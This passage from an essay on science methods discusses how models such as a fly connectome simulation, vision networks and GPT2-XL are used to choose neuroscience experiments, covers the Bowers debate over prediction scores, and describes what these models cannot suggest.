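Shiu and colleagues next used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of these produced it. Four of the 95 types predicted to produce no movement also did so. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types produced movement, so predicting no movement for every type would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Shiu and colleagues allow for this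 by reporting results with and without this screen. Of all 164 predictions they could check, 91 per cent were consistent with experiments, compared with 84 per cent when the screen was excluded.

One prediction led to a discovery about taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had suggested attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited the motor neuron, though not enough to cancel out a strong taste of sugar. As predicted, activating them in living flies made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards a weak sugar solution but did not stop them responding to a strong one. Activating the neurons for bitter tastes did stop that response.

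The evidence for this discovery comes from the flies, so it would stand even if the model were wrong about everything else. The record of predictions supports the model's accuracy and a modest general claim, that wiring and the type of chemical each neuron releases are enough to predict roughly how tastes and touches lead to movements. The model could easily have failed to predict this, because it treats all neurons as identical apart from their connections and chemicals and has almost no adjustable parameters.

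An experiment can confirm a model's prediction without confirming the model's explanation for it. Shiu and colleagues' model predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a grooming neuron, despite 78 connections between them, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons suppress the response, and silencing them removes the suppression, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried silencing them in a fly.

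### Images and sentences that drive the brain

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a neural network to control neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The network had been trained to label more than a million photographs. The researchers related its internal activity to the responses of particular neurons, then searched for images that the network predicted would make chosen neurons fire more strongly than natural images do. When they showed the monkeys these images, many of the neurons responded as predicted.

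One of the researchers explained the point of this in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". The researcher was claiming that the model is adequate for its purpose. The experiment supported the network's accuracy on images unlike those it had learned from. It did not test a theory of vision, because a failure would only have led the researchers to improve the network.

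Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did something similar with sentences. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers fitted a model that predicted the average response of the brain's language areas from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI. Its predictions for held-out sentences correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, where the noise ceiling was 0.56.

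They then used the fitted model to search about 1.8 million sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". New participants read both groups along with ordinary sentences.

| Response compared with ordinary sentences | Groups mixed together (3 people) | Groups in separate blocks (4 people) |
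|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen for a high response | 85.7% higher | 12.9% higher |
| Sentences chosen for a low response | 97.5% lower | 56.6% lower |

The effect was in the predicted direction in both designs, but its size varied widely. In the mixed design, the predictions for individual sentences correlated with the responses at 0.43, against a noise ceiling of about 0.62.

This is good evidence that the fitted model was accurate for new people and unusual sentences. But the model doesn't explain why the sentence about Turin excites the language areas more than the one about the couch. The two sentences differ in grammar, plausibility, familiarity and how easy they are to picture. To separate these effects, Tuckute and colleagues collected ratings of ten properties from 3,600 people and calculated how improbable each sentence was. Responses tended to be stronger for sentences that were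 improbable, ungrammatical or implausible. This fits surprisal theory, but the properties are correlated, so finding out which ones matter would require sentences that differ in only one.

Serre and Pavlick describe a 2025 model of this kind that predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to new kinds of images and in new animals. Its fitted weights also contain information about the neurons' types, shapes and connections, but Serre and Pavlick say that this does not reveal how the circuits compute. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, from 2026, finds that larger language models predict brain responses to language more accurately. It is not yet known whether larger models would also choose better sentences for an experiment.

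Serre and Pavlick also suggest an experiment that would test a general claim. Researchers can make a language model turn "good" into "bad" by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and the same pattern works in other contexts. A different pattern turns "good" into the Spanish "bueno". If people's concepts are organised similarly, the same kind of arithmetic should work on recordings of brain activity. A failure would count against this hypothesis about people, even though the idea came from a model.

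### Controlled experiments and prediction scores

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that the field relies far too much on prediction scores. They mainly criticise Brain-Score, which ranks neural networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour across large collections of images. They want modellers to use controlled experiments instead, changing one thing at a time to test a hypothesis about what causes the result.

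One of the studies in Brain-Score compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much people and networks rely on shape, but Brain-Score averages over the conditions, so its score doesn't show the comparison. A network's scores can also vary widely between similar datasets. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from an early visual area, which put it among the ten best, but 0.245 on another, which put it outside the best 110.

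A model can score highly even when it relies on a different feature from the one the brain uses. Marin Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to photographs, placed according to the object's category, and trained a network that classified the photographs by the patch. With some arrangements of the patches, the pattern of similarities among the network's responses matched that of monkey neurons as well as an ordinary network's did, although the monkeys were not relying on patches.

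A controlled experiment can expose differences in how people and networks recognize objects. When people see a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, they usually call it a cat, whereas many networks classify it by its texture. This result gives modellers something specific to fix, but a low prediction score doesn't show which part of a network is at fault.

Bowers's objection applies only partly to the experiments on monkeys and language areas. Those researchers changed what their subjects saw or read and got the responses they had predicted, which is more impressive than matching existing recordings. But they changed many features at once, so a network could have predicted the responses from features that merely accompany the ones that matter. Golan and colleagues' images answer the objection better because they separate features that normally occur together, although the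 images don't identify those features.

Several researchers replied to Bowers and colleagues. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues describe deep neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses. They point out that networks perform visual tasks and make predictions about any image, which psychological theories can't do. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept that current networks fail many psychological tests, but say that such limitations are often temporary. For instance, networks used to rely on texture, but some now rely more on shape, much as people do. They want models that both predict and explain. Linsley and Serre (2023), however, report in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks* that networks' strategies differ more from people's as networks become larger and more accurate.

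Bradley Love and Robert Mok cited Newell's 1973 paper to argue that controlled experiments have produced little more than trivia about the mind. In their response, Bowers and colleagues ask what other science refuses to break complicated phenomena into parts. They also deny that they want to abandon neural networks. They object to dismissing other models for being unable to process photographs, since some of those models explain results that networks don't.

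The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. For example, a controlled experiment revealed networks' bias towards texture and later networks overcame it, so both sides can claim a success. But if neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, no experiment can be evidence for or against neural networks in general, just as no experiment can refute algebra. Someone who wants a test has to state a narrower claim, such as that people recognise objects by modelling how images arise, and say which results would contradict it. Controlled experiments require researchers to do this, unlike prediction scores.

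### Where a model has nothing to propose

Researchers can use a model to choose experiments only on things the model represents. In the fly simulation, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so an inhibitory neuron switched on by itself has no activity to inhibit. A biologist who used the simulation to list promising neurons would therefore miss any that work by inhibiting ongoing activity.

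Real flies seem to have such neurons. Activating a type called Phantom makes a fly extend its proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which normally inhibits a third that promotes feeding. Earlier experiments had shown Phantom's effect, and the screen of 106 types revealed the same error in the model. Neither the earlier experiments nor the screen used the model to choose neurons.

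The earlier experiments also showed that another neuron type, Usnea, matters for feeding, although the model predicted that it would not. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea releases neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides in these neurons, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The failed prediction was therefore valuable, but the model could not have suggested the experiment that revealed the error.

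The screen of 106 types shows how misleading a model's suggestions can be. If Shiu and colleagues had tested only the 11 types for which the model predicted movement, they would have recorded a success rate of 91 per cent and missed four of the 14 types that produce it. They found those four because they tested every type that they had available and could find on the map. This takes more experiments than testing only the promising types, but researchers can discover what a model overlooks only if they choose some experiments without it.

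Tuckute and colleagues faced a different limit, because their main search could return only sentences that someone had already written. When they let a program alter sentences freely to change the predicted response, many of the results read like lists of words. The program's most unusual suggestions were the least reliable. In two people, the sentences designed for a high response raised it by 57 per cent, but those designed for a low response did not lower it, probably because the model had not learned from word lists.

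Choosing experiments by expected information gain has the same weakness. When two models both give an outcome a probability of 70 per cent, the expected gain is zero. If the outcome occurs 20 per cent of the time, someone who ran the experiment 100 times anyway would see it about 20 times instead of 70 and learn that both models were wrong.
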